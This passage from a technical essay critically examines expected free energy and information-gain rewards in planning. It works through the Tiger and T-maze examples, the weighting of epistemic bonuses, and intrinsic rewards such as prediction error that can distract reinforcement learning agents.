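This bound holds because an observation with little information can't move the belief far on average, and a small change in belief can't change expected reward by much. For a single choice between doors, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ drops out, and one sound can be worth at most $100\sqrt{2 \times 0.270} \approx 73.5$. Its actual value is 38.5. If the agent can walk away, the maximum is still 73.5 but the actual value is 0, so information gain sets an upper limit on an observation's value without guaranteeing that it has any.

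The main theorem, Theorem 5.5, turns this into a statement about whole policies. Write $\pi^*$ for the Bayes-optimal policy and $\epsilon_{IG}$ for its average information gain per step, and let $K = \epsilon_{IG}\,(C+1)/(1-\gamma)$. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^{\text{open}}) \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,K,$$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^{\text{EFE}}) \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,K - K.$$

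Here $\epsilon$ measures how badly the open-loop planner rates the actions that the optimal policy takes, and $C$ limits how much more often the other policies reach a given situation than the optimal policy does. The second bound is lower by the final term, which comes from the reward for information. Wei concludes that this reward closes part of the gap that open-loop planning leaves.

The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show that the policy with the epistemic term does better. It compares only upper bounds, and the policy with the better bound can still perform worse. The difference between the bounds can also be tiny. The final term is a fraction $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma R_{\max})$ of the information term before it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 11% if the largest reward is 1, and about 0.1% if it is 100, as in Tiger.

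The assumptions are even more restrictive. Wei requires an information gain of at least 2 nats at every step, for all three policies, because the proof replaces $\sqrt{2x}$ with the information gain $x$, and $\sqrt{2x}$ is no larger than $x$ only when $x$ is at least 2. A problem with two states cannot meet this requirement, since its entropy is at most 0.693 nats. An observation can supply 2 nats only if there are at least eight possible states and eight possible observations.

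The agent can't keep this up indefinitely if the hidden fact never changes, because the total information it can expect to gain is at most the fact's initial entropy. A million equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 13.8 nats, enough for six steps at the required rate. The theorem as stated therefore applies only to worlds that keep producing both new uncertainty and observations that resolve it. A looser version might hold without the requirement, but the two bounds would no longer have this simple form.

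Wei also assumes that the error $\epsilon$ is no larger for the policy with the epistemic term than for the plain open-loop policy, reasoning that a reward for information should make a policy more like the optimal one. That may often be true, but it is close to what the theorem is meant to show.

Wei calls the assumptions conservative and argues that many real problems are easier, because the hidden state becomes clear within a few steps and all three policies then perform almost equally well. This holds if the agent receives the informative observations without having to seek them. In Tiger, about four sounds are enough to tell where the tiger is, but the agent has to choose to listen, and the open-loop planner ends up 50 points behind.

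Adding the epistemic term to that planner at a weight of one point of reward per nat doesn't help. Each planned act of listening scores −0.73 instead of −1, but the planned belief stays at 0.5, so the plan still ends with opening a door worth −45. The agent therefore opens a door immediately. A larger weight would change this, but the theorem doesn't determine how large it must be.

### The mouse in the T-maze

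The best-known demonstrations of the epistemic term use a maze. In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) simulated a mouse that starts at the center of a T-maze. Cheese lies in either the upper left or upper right arm, and the mouse believes the two are equally likely. A cue in the lower arm shows which arm has the cheese. The mouse can move twice, but it cannot leave an upper arm once it enters. Its preference is 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for entering the wrong arm, and 0 for every other outcome.

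Sajid and colleagues ran three agents for 50 trials each, with no learning between trials. One minimized expected free energy, and in every trial it went to the cue and then to the cheese. One maximized only information gain, so it also went to the cue but then had no incentive to fetch the cheese. The third maximized expected utility. It began about half its trials by going to the cue and the other half by staying at the center, where it could only guess. Sajid and colleagues conclude that maximizing expected utility leads to purely exploitative behavior, and that agents doing so fail to use informative cues.

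But the third agent doesn't maximize expected utility in the way the Bayes-optimal policy does. Each agent chose among ten fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left arm" and "cue, then right arm". The list doesn't include "cue, then whichever arm the cue indicates", which is the only plan that makes the cue worth visiting. All ten sequences have an expected utility of 0, because an arm chosen without using the cue is as likely to bring −6 as 6.

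The tie also explains the agent's odd behavior. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard scheme, in which the agent adds up the probabilities of all sequences that share a first action, then takes the most probable action. Four of the ten sequences begin with the cue, four begin by staying at the center, and one begins with each upper arm. Since all ten are equally good, the cue and the center tie as the most probable first moves, and the agent never goes straight to an arm. The simulated agent behaved this way. When it happened to reach the cue, it went on to the arm that the cue indicated, so it could use information it already had, but its planning did not account for information it would gain later.

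A planner that accounts for how its beliefs will change needs no epistemic term here. An upper arm gives the outcome that matches the cheese's location 98% of the time, so visiting the cue and then following it has an expected value of $0.98 \times 6 - 0.02 \times 6 = 5.76$. Every plan that ignores the cue has an expected value of 0. The simulation therefore shows a fault in open-loop planning, not in the reward.

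It does show that the epistemic term can correct that fault. The cue supplies 0.693 nats of information, and a blind visit to an arm supplies about 0.595. Every sequence has the same expected utility, so this small difference is enough to favor the cue. In Tiger, where listening carries a penalty and opening a door is final, the same term is too weak.

### Sophisticated inference

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, moved active inference to closed-loop planning. Their agent considers more than what would happen if it took an action. It asks "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that". In the notation used here, and with the agent choosing the best action at each later step, the new expected free energy is

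$$G(b,a) = -\rho(b,a) - IG(b,a) + \sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,\min_{a'} G\big(b'_{a,o},a'\big).$$

The minimum is now inside the sum over observations. This is the Bellman equation for the belief MDP with information gain added to the reward, except that the sign is flipped, so a maximum becomes a minimum, and there is no discounting. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) relates the recursion to dynamic programming, the standard way of solving such equations backward from the last step. Some versions soften the minimum. The formula in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), which applies the scheme to cooperating agents, gives every later action some probability and favors those with lower expected free energy, so the agent plans as if it will sometimes choose a worse action.

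Da Costa and colleagues asked when active inference maximizes reward. They made the preference for a state proportional to $\exp(\beta R(s))$, where a larger $\beta$ makes the agent care more about reward, and took the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity. They also assumed that the agent knows how the world works and computes its beliefs exactly. Under these conditions, the standard scheme maximizes reward only when the agent plans one step ahead, while the sophisticated scheme does so over any finite number of steps.

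The standard scheme can fail even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a ferry lands at random on one of two islands, and the agent must then walk north on one and south on the other. No fixed sequence of moves suits both islands, even though the agent will see where it has landed. Planning backward from the last step gives an action for each situation, and the sophisticated scheme reproduces this method in the limit. Da Costa and colleagues expect the sophisticated scheme to outperform the standard one by a wide margin on most tasks that require maximizing reward. They add that the published algorithm generally computes beliefs only approximately, which weakens the guarantee.

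In the limit of large $\beta$, differences in reward outweigh everything else in the objective, and the epistemic term only breaks ties between equally good plans. So active inference provably maximizes reward exactly where its epistemic term can no longer outweigh a difference in reward, and it does so because it uses closed-loop planning.

The two ingredients can be separated in the two small problems. The results below use one point of reward per nat of information and, for Tiger, no discounting.

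| Planner | Tiger: expected task reward | T-maze: first move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-loop, task reward only | −45 | no reason to prefer the cue |
| Open-loop, with information gain | −45 | cue |
| Closed-loop, task reward only | 5.2 | cue |
| Closed-loop, with information gain | 5.2 | cue |

The epistemic term doesn't change the closed-loop planner's choices in Tiger, because the planner already prefers to listen at leads below three. At a lead of three, only 0.034 nats of information remain to be gained, which is far too little to delay opening the door.

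In other problems the epistemic term may do harm. The closed-loop value already includes the reward that information will bring, and the epistemic term rewards the same information again. Wei therefore says that the sophisticated scheme is no longer an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. Without the term, the scheme would be that policy. The term may lead the agent to gather more information than the task warrants, depending on the problem and the strength of the agent's preferences.

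### Where the term comes from

Defenders of active inference can reply that this is the wrong standard for judging expected free energy. As Wei recounts, the quantity appeared in 2015 with the informal argument that an agent that minimizes free energy should choose the actions it expects to minimize free energy. Its advocates have since grounded it in the free energy principle, a theory about how things that persist over time must behave. On this account, open-loop dynamics follow naturally from the derivation, and the epistemic term is not something added to a reward to help a planner.

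*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) treats an agent's choice of action as an inference. The agent starts out expecting to follow policies of low expected free energy, and acts accordingly. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) rewrites the improbability of the paths that an agent's own states can take through time as an expected free energy, under certain constraints, so the most probable paths are those with the lowest expected free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy a "fairly universal objective function" because it contains terms from several other accounts of optimal behavior, including the theory of how to design informative experiments. Reward maximization is a special case, which applies when an agent has no uncertainty left to resolve.

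If the derivation works, the epistemic term isn't arbitrary. But the derivation doesn't show that adding the term improves task performance, because a theory of how persisting systems behave includes no task reward. Its defenders can't set reward aside when they present the T-maze either, because Sajid and colleagues rank the agents there by a score for finding cheese. Da Costa and colleagues appeal instead to evidence that people explore deliberately and keep their options open, even in experiments that ask them to maximize reward. This is weak evidence for a separate epistemic drive, since a Bayes-optimal reward maximizer also explores deliberately. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that exploring generally brings more reward in the long run.

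The derivation itself is in dispute. Wei notes that it needs a "precise agent" assumption, on which the agent's future actions and observations are equally uncertain, and that nobody has established whether real environments satisfy it. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, raise a more basic objection. They start from *variational free energy*, the established quantity that an agent minimizes to fit its beliefs to observations it has already made, and ask what the natural version for future observations would be. They require it to keep two properties: minimizing it should bring the agent's beliefs closer to the correct ones, and it should bound how probable the agent's model makes the observations. They call the result the free energy of the future. Next to expected free energy, it reads

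$$\begin{aligned}
\text{free energy of the future} &= \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid \mathbf a)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid o,\mathbf a) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big],\\
\text{expected free energy} &= \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid \mathbf a)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid \mathbf a) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The two lines differ only in that the first uses the belief after the observation and the second uses the belief before it. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the information gain. This term has a positive sign in the free energy of the future, so minimizing that quantity discourages information gain, but it has a negative sign in expected free energy. The drive to explore therefore comes from choosing the earlier belief, and extending free energy forward in time doesn't require that choice. Cooper and Velasquez also summarize the result as showing that the straightforward extension doesn't produce exploration.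 Millidge and colleagues propose another objective that does, the free energy of the expected future, which researchers have also applied to standard reinforcement learning benchmarks.

Even researchers who accept expected free energy don't all use the same formula for it. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) compares four formulas and relates them through bounds that hold only under stated assumptions. One assumption is that the agent's forecasts and goals use the same probabilities for what it will observe in each state. Wei shows that the popular split into pragmatic and epistemic value is itself a lower bound on the full expression in the second line above. Minimizing a lower bound is awkward because the agent can keep lowering it while the full expected free energy stays high. Variational free energy, by contrast, is an upper bound on surprise, so minimizing it limits how large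 the surprise can be.

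## How large a reward for information should be

Wei's theorem does not determine how large a reward for information an open-loop planner needs. Suppose the agent receives $w$ points per nat, so it plans with the reward $R + w\,IG$. Tiger is simple enough that we can calculate which values of $w$ work.

### The weight that Tiger needs

An open-loop planner's belief stays the same throughout a plan, so every planned sound brings the same information gain. If the planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead without discounting, each sound adds $w\,IG(b) - 1$ to the plan's value. The agent listens, updates its belief and plans again if this amount is positive, and opens a door if it is negative.

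The information gain from the next sound is 0.270 nats when neither side leads, 0.145 at a lead of one, 0.035 at a lead of two and 0.0066 at a lead of three. The agent stops listening once $w$ times the gain falls below 1.

| Points per nat ($w$) | What the open-loop planner does | Expected task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 3.7 | opens a door at once | −45 |
| 3.7 to 6.9 | listens once | −7.5 |
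| 6.9 to 29 | waits for a lead of two | 4.0 |
| 29 to 152 | waits for a lead of three | 5.2 |
| 152 to about 850 | waits for a lead of four | 4.2 |

At any weight between 29 and 152, the planner does as well as the Bayes-optimal policy, even though it still plans without accounting for what it will hear. Here $J_R(M(R+\phi))$ exceeds $J_R(M(R))$ by 50 points. Setting the weight too low is much worse than setting it too high, because listening unnecessarily loses only one point each time and the gain from listening shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more certain.

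The right weight also depends on how far the planner looks ahead. A closed-loop planner that looks one sound ahead listens to the first sound without any bonus, but after that it needs the same weights as the open-loop planner. Once one side leads, a single further sound can't make the other door the better choice, so the planner calculates that listening again has no value for the task. A planner that looks two sounds ahead needs a weight of about 20 to wait for a lead of three, and one that looks three sounds ahead needs no bonus.

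A bonus can only harm a closed-loop planner with no depth limit, though in Tiger only a large bonus does so. Waiting for a lead of four instead of three gains 0.026 nats on average and loses 0.97 points of task reward. The planner waits for a lead of four once $w$ exceeds about 37. Weights between 29 and 37 therefore suit both the open-loop planner and the unlimited one. A weight of 100 also suits the open-loop planner but would reduce the unlimited planner's task reward.

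All these numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, so a weight for information is meaningless until that scale is fixed. Dividing every reward in Tiger by 100 makes the prize worth 0.1, the tiger −1 and listening −0.01. The best policy for maximizing expected task reward stays the same, but the open-loop planner now waits for a lead of three when $w$ is between 0.29 and 1.52, which makes a weight of 1 ideal.

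### The argument for a weight of one

Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference removes the need to choose a weight for information gain. The pragmatic and epistemic values in expected free energy are both measured in nats, and neither has a coefficient, so information gain has a weight of 1. They prove that the recursive form amounts to closed-loop planning with $w = 1$, assuming that there is no discounting and that observing doesn't change the hidden fact. The result would apply to scanning a bridge for cracks but not to drilling out a sample.

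The proof is sound, but the weight it produces depends on the units of reward. The pragmatic value is in nats only if it is the logarithm of a preference distribution. Cooper and Velasquez use the task's rewards instead to avoid calibrating preferences, which earlier critics had identified as a source of hidden tuning. This moves the hidden tuning into the reward table. If Tiger's rewards are logarithms of probabilities, the agent's preferences make finding the prize $e^{110}$, or about $10^{48}$, times as probable as meeting the tiger. If the rewards are first divided by 100, the ratio is about 3, and the task provides no basis for choosing between the two scales.

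Wei writes the missing choice into the formula. If the preferred observations follow $\tilde P(o) \propto \exp(\lambda R(o))$, then dividing the objective by $\lambda$ gives

$$\rho(b,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,IG(b,a),$$

up to a constant. The weight on information is therefore $1/\lambda$, and the designer has to choose $\lambda$, which does the same job as $\beta$ in Da Costa and colleagues' work. Wei warns that an agent with too small a $\lambda$ may be distracted by information, and recommends a value at which total reward outweighs total information. This is good advice for a closed-loop planner, but the open-loop planner in Tiger does best with a small $\lambda$, between about 0.007 and 0.035.

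If a designer states real preferences as probabilities, the weight of 1 follows, and one could consistently argue that designers ought to do this. They would still have to decide how improbable meeting the tiger should be, which amounts to choosing the weight.

### Testing a weight of one

A default weight could still work well in practice, and Cooper and Velasquez tested their default on a range of tasks. They mainly compare two closed-loop planners that search equally far ahead, one with the task reward alone and one with information gain added at $w = 1$. They also tested planners with larger weights, planners that look only one step ahead, and an agent rewarded for information alone. That last agent did no better than chance on the tasks where they report its results.

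In the simplest tasks, as in Tiger, the agent gathers information and then makes one final choice. In Diagnosis, it has two tests for telling four conditions apart. Each test is right 80% of the time and gives a reward of −1. Naming the right condition gives 10, and naming a wrong one gives −50. In Bandit, the agent can inspect four arms before pulling one. The best arm gives 10 and the others give 1. In Tileworld, it scans a grid to find a target. Each scan indicates, with 80% accuracy, which half of the grid the target is in.

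The agent moves around in the other two tasks. In RockSample[7,8], it crosses a 7×7 grid with eight rocks, checks them from a distance and collects the ones it believes are good. In Structural Inspection, it visits components, runs either a cheap test or an accurate one on them, and declares each component sound or faulty. The table gives the success rate, which for Structural Inspection is the share of correct verdicts, followed by the average task reward.

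| Task | Task reward only | Weight 1 | Larger weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger | 99.5%, 5.15 | 99.5%, 5.23 | 99.4%, 5.19 ($w=20$) |
| Diagnosis | 89.2%, −2.37 | 97.1%, −1.50 | 99.3%, −3.63 ($w=100$) |
| Bandit | 69.6%, 5.65 | 87.3%, 6.27 | 99.8%, 3.78 ($w=100$) |
| Tileworld 8×8 | 2.5% | 66.5% | 98.0% ($w=100$) |
| RockSample[7,8] | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 ($w=5$) |
| Inspection, 8 components | 73.0%, −17.85 | 87.9%, −20.60 | 94.9%, −22.82 ($w=5$) |
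| Inspection, 16 components | 78.2%, −46.09 | 86.1%, −45.71 | 91.4%, −43.51 ($w=5$) |

Adding information gain at a weight of 1 often helps a great deal, and it seems to do so by making up for not planning far ahead. The planners looked six steps ahead in Tiger, three in Diagnosis, and two in Bandit and Tileworld. In Tiger, three steps are already enough for the best policy, so all three planners in the first row should behave identically and average about 5.2, and the differences between them are due to chance.

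In Diagnosis, the reward-only planner stops testing when each test has given one result two more times than the other. At that point, naming a condition is worth 3.15 and the planner values another test at 3.11. The gap is only 0.04 points, so almost any bonus would make it keep testing. A planner that looked five tests ahead would also keep testing, even without a bonus, and would average about −1.5, the same as the agent with the epistemic term.

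In Tileworld, the most extreme case, the reward-only planner never scanned in an earlier run. Two scans raise the chance of picking the right tile from 1/64 to 1/25. That increase is worth 1.46 points, but the scans take away 2, so a planner that looks only two scans ahead doesn't start. Four scans would raise the chance to about 1/10, which is worth 5.2 points, and would take away only 4, so the planner fails because its two-step horizon is too short.

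Looking further ahead requires a lot of computation. Tileworld has six scans with two outcomes each, so a search two steps deep covers 144 sequences and one four steps deep covers 20,736. The bonus needs only an entropy calculation at each step. I think this is the best case for it: information gain is a cheap, rough estimate of value that lies beyond the planner's horizon. Cooper and Velasquez also used the epistemic term in this way, to evaluate the points where a sampling-based search breaks off. In Diagnosis, that search succeeded 98.0% of the time, against 71.3% for a standard sampling planner with the same number of simulations. (The standard planner chose tests at random in its simulations, so it was not a strong opponent.)

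The Tileworld result also depends on the unit of information. At one point per nat, two scans earn a bonus of 0.39. Added to the 1.46 points the scans are worth to the task, this makes 1.85, less than the 2 points they take away, so on the published settings the agent with the epistemic term shouldn't scan either. At one point per bit, the bonus is 0.56 and the total is 2.02, just enough for the agent to start scanning. In Tiger, an agent that looked one step ahead with a weight of 20 listened 4.25 times on average. This fits 20 points per bit, whereas 20 points per nat would have made it stop after about 2.7 sounds. The experiments therefore seem to have measured information in bits, although the argument for a weight of 1 depends on nats. Cooper and Velasquez consider the difference unimportant because weights from 0.5 to 2 earned nearly the same reward in their tests, but on the 8×8 grid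 the unit appears to determine whether the agent looks for the target at all.

Structural Inspection with eight components is a clear exception to the claim that the epistemic term matches or beats reward-only planning. The reward-only planner gave fewer correct verdicts but earned more, −17.85 against −20.60. The two planners missed nearly the same small number of faults, 0.07 and 0.08 per episode, so the reward-only planner's extra mistakes were nearly all false alarms. A false alarm gives a reward of only −5, while a missed fault gives −50. A designer who considers false alarms more serious than that should raise the penalty for them.

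Larger weights also beat a weight of 1 on RockSample[7,8] and on the inspection task with 16 components. They earned low rewards on the other tasks, but this doesn't show that tuning fails, because Cooper and Velasquez had tuned the weights of 20 and 100 for success rate. When Cooper and Velasquez varied the weight and looked at reward, the best weight was 0.5 or 1 on all five tasks for which they list one.

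They argue that a default is safer than a weight tuned on another task, and tuned weights did transfer poorly. The weight of 20 from Tiger, for instance, averaged −0.16 on a small test problem where a weight of 1 averaged 0.39. That problem has rewards of 1 and −1 and a penalty of 0.1 for each observation, a tenth of Tiger's penalty. A weight of 20 there is like a weight of 200 in Tiger, so part of the failure comes from the same problem of scale.

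### When a weight of one is enough

Cooper and Velasquez also give a formula meant to predict where a weight of 1 will do well. It covers an agent that can make one observation before choosing between two options. If the observation is right with probability $p$, takes away $c$ points and supplies $I$ nats, and the right and wrong choices give $R^+$ and $R^-$, then observing pays when $w$ exceeds

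$$\frac{c - (p-\tfrac12)(R^+ - R^-)}{I}.$$

For Tiger, the formula gives $(1 - 0.35 \times 110)/0.270$, or about −139, but the paper reports −5.04. For the small test problem, the formula gives about −3.1, but the paper reports +0.60 and uses that value to explain why its agent gathers too much information there. That explanation fails with the corrected value.

A larger difficulty is that the formula sets no upper limit on the weight. When the threshold is negative, the agent would observe even at a weight of zero, so the first observation needs no bonus. Cooper and Velasquez also ran simulations, which are more informative. They generated 100 two-state problems at random and counted a weight of 1 as near-optimal if its reward was within 5% or half a point of the best, whichever was larger. A weight of 1 was near-optimal in 9% of the problems for planners looking one step ahead, 22% for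 two steps and 32% for three.

They advise against the method when the penalty for a wrong choice is no larger than the reward for a right one, and when an agent learns enough just by moving toward its goal. Discounting also removes the benefit. In Diagnosis, the epistemic term raised the success rate by 7.8 percentage points without discounting and by 1.0 at $\gamma = 0.95$, but lowered it by 1.6 at $\gamma = 0.90$. So a weight of 1 is a reasonable first guess for short-sighted planners on tasks with rewards of roughly this size, but a designer should still check it.

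### The optimal reward problem

Choosing a good weight is part of a more general problem, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues approach through evolution in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place before they eat, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in a reward for exploring because exploring helped animals to reproduce. Psychologists once proposed that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food, but children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned this, and animals keep exploring when no food follows.

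They treat evolution as a designer with one objective, fitness, which installs a different objective in the animal. In the notation used here, the designer wants the total of $R$ to be high and can install any reward $\tilde R$ from a set $\mathcal R$. The *optimal reward* is

$$\tilde R^* = \arg\max_{\tilde R \in \mathcal R} J_R\big(M(\tilde R)\big),$$

averaged over the environments the agent may face. The installed reward shapes what the agent does, but only $R$ counts in judging the result. If $\mathcal R$ includes $R$ itself, the optimal reward can't do worse than $R$. For an exact planner with a correct model, it can't do better either. On this view, a reward for food and a reward for novelty have the same standing, since neither is fitness. They differ only in how directly they serve it.

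Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested an agent with limits. A simulated bird lives on a 3×3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer counts only worms eaten. The reward given to the bird is a weighted sum of two parts, one for eating and one for taking an action it hasn't recently taken in its current position. Neither part measures information, but the second makes the bird search systematically.

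In Sorg and colleagues' first experiment, the bird can see the worm, which may be up to eight steps away, but plans only $d$ steps ahead. They searched for the best pair of weights separately at each planning depth. At depth 0 the bird acts at random, so no reward helps. At depth 8 or more it can always plan its way to the worm, and rewarding only worms is already optimal. At depths in between, the second part of the reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning at least two steps further ahead.

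The second experiment makes the worm invisible until the bird reaches it. This bird plans without a depth limit, but it treats what it currently sees as the whole state, so it can't remember which corridors it has already checked.

| Bird | Reward for eating | Reward for less recent actions | Worms per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Designer's own reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
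| Best installed reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
| Tracks a belief and plans with it | — | — | 0.1153 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird ate far less than one that moved at random. The best installed reward put almost seven times as much weight on actions the bird had taken less recently as on eating, and it brought the bird to 65% of the eating rate of a bird that keeps track of where the worm could be. The bird did badly with the designer's reward because it lacked this memory, and adding the memory was the better remedy. If the designer couldn't add it, changing the reward was a good substitute.

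These experiments support explicit rewards for exploration more strongly than the argument for a fixed weight does, because the optimal reward problem doesn't assume that one weight suits every agent. But the weights have to be found by search. Sorg and colleagues found theirs by simulating many birds in the same environment where they later tested them. A designer needs a good simulator to run such a search, and should expect to repeat it when the planner improves. Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that unlimited agents gain nothing from an installed reward that differs from the designer's, which would mean that such rewards can help less as agents get better.

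### Weights that change as the agent learns

A designer can also let the weight vary over time. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual form, in which the weight on an intrinsic reward may shrink as training goes on. They also relate a fixed weight to a constraint. Suppose the designer wants the highest task reward among policies that do at least a certain amount of exploring. The weight is then the task reward the agent gives up for the last unit of exploration. In Tiger, the figure of 37 points per nat is the task reward given up for more certainty than the task justifies. This figure depends on how much exploration the designer demands, so it can't be derived without considering the designer's purposes.

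Caron and colleagues prefer information gain to rewards for prediction error because information gain fades to zero as the agent becomes certain. This limits the harm a badly chosen weight can do. In Tiger, the agent can earn at most $0.693w$ points from information however long it listens, so no finite weight will make it listen forever. Other bonuses can persist and pull the agent away from the task, unless they are designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

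*Information-directed sampling*, a method that Russo and Van Roy developed for bandit problems, recalculates the trade-off at every step. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Let $\delta$ be an option's expected regret, which is the reward the agent expects to lose by not choosing the best option, and let $g$ be its information gain about which option is best. The agent picks the option, or the random mixture of options, with the lowest *information ratio*,

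$$\Gamma = \frac{\delta^2}{g}.$$

Suppose a doctor treats a long series of patients with one of two drugs. The favored drug has an expected regret of 4 and would supply 0.1 nats of information, so its ratio of squared regret to information is 160. The less familiar drug has a regret of 6 but would supply 0.5 nats, for a ratio of 72. The doctor tries the less familiar drug because its ratio is lower. After more patients, the favored drug's regret has fallen to 1 and the information it would supply to 0.05 nats, for a ratio of 20. The other drug still has a regret of 6 but would supply 0.2 nats, for a ratio of 180, so the doctor goes back to the favored drug.

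Minimizing the ratio has the same effect as a bonus of $\delta/2g$ points per nat, where $\delta$ and $g$ belong to the agent's current choice. The agent therefore sets its own weight in the right units. Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every ratio by 10,000, and switching from nats to bits also multiplies them all by a common factor, so neither change affects their order. Dividing Tiger's rewards by 100 turned a useless weight into an ideal one, but it can't change what an agent that minimizes the information ratio chooses.

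The rule compares only the regret and the information of the next choice. It suits problems in which the same options stay available and each choice both earns reward and provides information. It doesn't plan a sequence of observations that are useful only together, such as two sounds in the version of Tiger where the agent can walk away. Cooper and Velasquez write that a version of the rule adapted to their tasks would be informative, but they did not test one.

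## Rewards for information that distort the task

Finding a good weight doesn't help if the intrinsic reward measures the wrong thing. Computing information gain requires a belief about everything the agent doesn't know, so designers often reward something simpler that usually accompanies learning, such as the agent's error in predicting what it just saw. An agent that maximizes such a reward will seek out situations where the substitute is high but it learns nothing.

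### The noisy television

Suppose an agent keeps a model of its surroundings and receives a reward whenever the model predicts the next observation badly. Familiar places become predictable, the reward there fades, and the agent moves on. But in 2018 Burda and colleagues described how a television that switches channels at random stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent never leaves.

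In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) reproduce the problem with eight squares in a row. The agent starts at one end, and the only task reward is at the other. Near the start, an action called "watch TV" moves the agent at random between two neighboring squares. The agent's model correctly predicts the result of any other move after seeing it once, but it predicts the result of watching television correctly only half the time. When the weight on prediction error is 4, watching earns an average of 1 point per step indefinitely. At that weight or above, the agent reliably learned to watch television instead of collecting the task reward.

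The opposite approach, rewarding an agent for observations it predicts well, can also distort the task. Such a reward can be useful, for example to keep a driverless car away from erratic vehicles, but in a safe place the agent can maximize it by staring at a blank wall. Lidayan and colleagues, who credit this point to Rhinehart and colleagues, add that a driverless taxi might avoid Times Square because it can't predict the advertisements.

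In Tiger, a large enough bonus for surprise makes the agent listen forever. Suppose the agent receives $w$ points per nat of surprise. Its expected bonus for listening is then $w$ times the entropy of the next sound. That entropy is 0.693 nats for the first sound. It is at least 0.423 nats for every later one, because even an agent that knew where the tiger was could not predict which sounds would come from the wrong side. If $w$ is above 2.4, the expected bonus therefore always exceeds the 1 point that the agent loses by listening.

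### Noise, ignorance and trivia

The 0.423 nats come from noise in the sounds, which no amount of listening removes. Caron and colleagues separate this *aleatoric* uncertainty from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would reduce. As before, information gain is the total uncertainty about the next observation $o$ minus the part due to noise. With $\theta$ for the unknown facts, the gain expected from action $a$ is

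$$H\big[p(o\mid a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[H\big[p(o\mid a,\theta)\big]\Big].$$

If the agent knows that a television's output is random, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. A common approximation is to train several neural networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. If they all agree that the outcome is random, the agent has nothing left to learn and gets no reward.

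Caron and colleagues prove that a reward for information gain fades to zero, assuming that the agent's prior doesn't rule out the true dynamics. Even then, the fading can be slow. For one class of models, they give a rate of $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$ after $n$ observations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the model's input and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the dynamics are. If $\alpha=1$, cutting the reward to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data when $d=2$ and 100 million times as much when $d=6$. The reward can therefore distort behavior throughout a real training run, even if it would eventually vanish.

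Learnable information can also be useless. Burda and colleagues responded to the noisy television problem with *random network distillation*, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting features of the current observation rather than the next one. If the television shuffles a few channels, they soon become familiar and the reward fades. But Lidayan and colleagues point out that endless new channels would keep the reward coming, so the agent may again watch forever.

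Information gain doesn't solve this, because it counts irrelevant facts the same as relevant ones. Suppose the room in Tiger also contains 100 cups, each with a coin underneath. Looking under a cup loses 1 point and reveals which way up the coin is, which has nothing to do with the tiger. Each look gains 0.693 nats, so at any weight above 1.44 the bonus exceeds the lost point. The open-loop planner needed a weight of at least 29 to listen properly. At that weight, it would also look under all the cups and lose 100 points, twice what the bonus had gained it.

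### An alarm that may never ring

A reward for information could also fail to make an agent gather it, whether or not the information is useful. Viteri and colleagues test for this by checking whether the policies that maximize an intrinsic reward collect the best evidence available.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes dark. In play mode, the display never shows this, but it keeps responding to the agent's button presses with digits and random colors. The agent already knows the rule that produces them, so it learns nothing by watching. It can hear the alarm in both modes. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to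 it ringing at the second, and so on.

To compare two policies, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the history that one collects can stand in for the history that the other would have collected. Let $E$ be the first policy's history and $T$ the one to imitate. The imitation uses a randomized procedure $G$ that sees $E$ but doesn't know which world $Q$ is the actual one. Its error is

$$\delta(E,T)=\inf_G\,\sup_Q\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(GE(Q),\,T(Q)\big),$$

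where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In words: choose the best procedure, then judge it in the world where it does worst. The first policy explores at least as much as the second if this error can be made as small as one likes by letting the first policy collect for longer. It explores strictly more if the reverse is false.

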